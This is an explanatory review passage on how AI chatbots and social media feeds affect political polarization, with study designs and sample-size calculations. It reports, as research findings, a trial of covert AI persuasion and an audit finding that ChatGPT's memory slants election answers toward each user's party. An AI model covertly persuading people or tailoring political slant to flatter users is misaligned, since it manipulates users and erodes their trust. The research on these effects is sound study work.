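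A chatbot's style may affect disagreement and dislike differently. In two experiments with 1,035 people, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that a chatbot that argued back reduced issue polarization, while a receptive one did more to reduce dislike. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages moderated opinions on issues but had weaker and less consistent effects on regard for opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared conversations with a bot representing the other party to conversations about cats and dogs. In one experiment with 1,069 people, the political conversation raised the odds of choosing to chat with the other side by about 33%.

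Researchers often measure affective polarization as the difference between someone's feelings towards the two parties. If a person rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20, the gap is 60. It falls to 50 if they rate the other party 10 points higher or their own 10 points lower. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found that the gap narrowed in both ways in an experiment with 1,983 US adults, so an analyst should ask for the two ratings separately.

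### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Before chatbots became common, researchers asked similar questions about social media. The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers reduced the share of content from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

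The change in political content was smaller than those percentages suggest. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what a typical user saw, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting those like-minded posts by a third would remove a little over 1% of everything in the feed. The experiment is good evidence that a moderate change in one platform's feed doesn't quickly alter people's attitudes. But it could have missed an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size found in the eight-week trial of covert AI persuasion.

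Another of the 2020 experiments replaced the usual feeds on Facebook and Instagram with posts in reverse chronological order. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Neither issue polarization nor affective polarization changed significantly over three months. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either.

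Changing the tone of the content had a clearer effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X before the 2024 presidential election. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down for a week. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel more than 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. This is an effect on dislike of the other party, and a week is too short to show whether it would last or build up.

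The results on X and Facebook conflict less than they appear to. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 2-point change is 0.08 standard deviations, which is within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The X experiment also changed exposure to hostile posts, which can come from any source, while the Facebook experiment changed exposure to posts from like-minded friends, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

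### Chatbots outside the laboratory

Field studies of AI mostly measure what chatbots write or what users type, not what users come to believe. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterms. ChatGPT answered the same election questions on each participant's account with and without its memory of earlier conversations, and two AI judges rated the political slant of the answers. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized.

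Memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans apart by less than 0.2 points on the judges' seven-point scale. If typical supporters of the two parties would be 4 points apart on that scale, this corresponds to a tailoring strength τ of about 0.04. The debates studied by Jiang and colleagues implied a value about ten times as high. The audit leaves out anything users reveal in the question itself, so total tailoring could be greater. Still, for memory alone to produce large camps, people would have to respond very strongly to small differences in emphasis.

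A slanted assistant's influence also depends on how often people discuss politics with it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of that content was practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. The conversations come from public datasets and don't represent all users, but they suggest that a slanted assistant has few chances to influence most people's politics.

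### Different causes can produce the same two camps

Even a perfect survey of everyone's opinions could not identify the model that produced them. Michaud and Jansson show that tailoring and echo chambers can substitute for each other. If the AI doesn't rewrite senders' posts, the two groups' final positions depend on tailoring τ and assortativity η (how much each group hears its own side) only through

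$$q = \tau + (1-\tau)\,\eta$$

In the first society, a chatbot tailors its messages with τ = 0.7, and everyone hears the same sources. The second has no chatbot, but its groups mostly hear their own side, with η = 0.7. The third has both a tailoring chatbot and groups that mostly hear their own side, with τ = 0.25 and η = 0.6. All three have q = 0.7, so with β = 2 they have the same polarized state, at −0.81 and 0.81. Switching off the chatbot would end the split in the first society, but that option doesn't exist in the second.

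Data on who knows whom aren't enough to identify why people's opinions differ because, as Jones and colleagues point out, influence between friends, people's choice of friends and shared surroundings all produce similar patterns. If chatbot users hold more extreme opinions than their neighbours, the chatbot may have made them more extreme, or people with extreme opinions may use it more.

### What scattered participants can't show

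Randomly assigning individuals solves the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot, but it can miss effects that arise only when many people in the same place are using it. A simple way to write the difference is

$$y_i = a + b\,T_i + c\,s$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s opinion, $T_i$ is 1 if that person has the AI conversation and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the share of the community that has it. Comparing treated and untreated people in the same community gives $b$. Treating everyone changes the average by $b + c$.

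Suppose each conversation raises a person's opinion by 10 points, and friends then average their opinions, with balanced weights, until they agree. If half the community was treated, everyone ends up 5 points higher. Treated and untreated neighbours now have the same opinion, so $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 10. Comparing them at that point would show no effect, even though the conversations had raised everyone's opinion.

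The 2020 Facebook experiment avoided most of this contamination because its participants were only about one in 10,000 of the platform's 231 million monthly US users. But this also meant that few of their friends were in the experiment. If a new feed would change what millions of people post, and those posts would change their friends' opinions, the experiment could not have detected this effect. It was also too small to tip a population in which 5% of people have to convert first.

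### Events that move opinion without AI

Simply comparing polarization before and after people start using AI doesn't help much to test the predictions, because other events can have larger effects. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes polls around the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure. If we score belief in Ford as 100, belief in Kavanaugh as 0 and being unsure as 50, the average rose only from 53 to 56, but the standard deviation, a measure of polarization, rose from 38 to 44.

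Events also change how people use chatbots. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, US users' political conversations contained more opinions, stronger emotion and more extreme positions. Conversations by users elsewhere showed no comparable change. If a company had updated its chatbot that week, an analyst comparing US conversations before and after the update might have wrongly attributed the change to it.

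### A study that could separate the models

Researchers could deal with all three problems by assigning whole communities at random. They would choose many towns or colleges with few friendships between them and ask people there about their opinions and friends. They would then randomly assign each community to have 0%, 10% or 50% of its people discuss a policy with an AI. Those people would be chosen at random, and everyone else would talk to the AI about a neutral subject. Later surveys would cover both the people who discussed the policy and their friends who did not. National events would affect all the communities, so they would not bias the comparison.

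| Model | Friends who did not discuss the policy | Community average, 50% treated compared with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Move towards treated friends, who move part of the way back | Five times the change |
| Passing on facts | Move towards treated friends, who keep their gains | Five times the change or less, as people hear facts they already know |
| Bounded confidence | Move only if a treated friend's new opinion is within reach | Depends on starting opinions and may even be smaller |
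| Threshold contagion | Hardly move until several friends have converted | Can be far more than five times the change |

Suppose a conversation converts 21% of the people treated, as the single open conversation did in the eight-week trial, and everyone else has ten contacts and converts once three of them have. Treating 10% of the community converts about 2%, which is below the critical share of 5.2% in the earlier threshold model. Treating 50% converts about 10%, which is enough to tip the community if the converts don't change back. Under averaging, there would be no tipping point between these two levels of treatment.

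To study tailoring, the researchers could also assign some communities a chatbot that leans towards each user's views and other communities a chatbot that argues the same position to everyone. They would need to measure the gap between the two sides as well as average opinion. Such a study might push a real town into a lasting belief, which is an ethical problem. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content instead of increasing it, partly to avoid doing harm. A study of communities could use a minor local issue and stop if opinion moved too far.

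### How many people it would take

In the running example, conversations with 5% of people leave an average effect of 0.17 points after a month. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group in an individual experiment needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. With σ = 25 and δ = 0.167, this gives the earlier figure of about 350,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

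Assigning communities takes many more people, because residents of the same place tend to have similar opinions. The number of communities in each group is

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between community averages, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation within a community, and $m$ is the number of people surveyed in each. If $\sigma_b$ is 2.5 points, $\sigma_w$ is just under 25 and $m$ is 1,000, the study needs about 3,900 communities in each group. Surveying more people in each place hardly helps, because differences between communities account for most of the uncertainty.

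Surveying people beforehand helps much more. If community averages usually drift apart by only 0.5 points between surveys, and the part of people's later answers that their earlier answers don't explain has a standard deviation of 15, the number falls to about 270.

| Share treated | Effect after a month, in points | Communities per group, one survey | Communities per group, surveys before and after |
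|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 3,900 | 270 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 970 | 67 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 39 | 3 |

Three communities per group would be too few to trust in practice, because one unusual town could determine the result. These numbers also apply only to comparing average opinion with that in untreated communities, and a change in spread can be far harder to detect. If opinions follow a bell curve and the 5% of people who have conversations are a random sample who all shift by the same amount, the standard deviation rises by only about 0.01 points after a month, from 25.00 to 25.01. Even if people were assigned individually rather than by community, detecting that rise would take more than 40 million people in each group.

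Treating half of a community makes the study affordable, but researchers would probably have to pay people to take part, since only about 1% answer a campaign's texts. The study would then measure how opinions spread once people have had the conversation. The analyst would still need a separate estimate of how many people a real campaign could reach.
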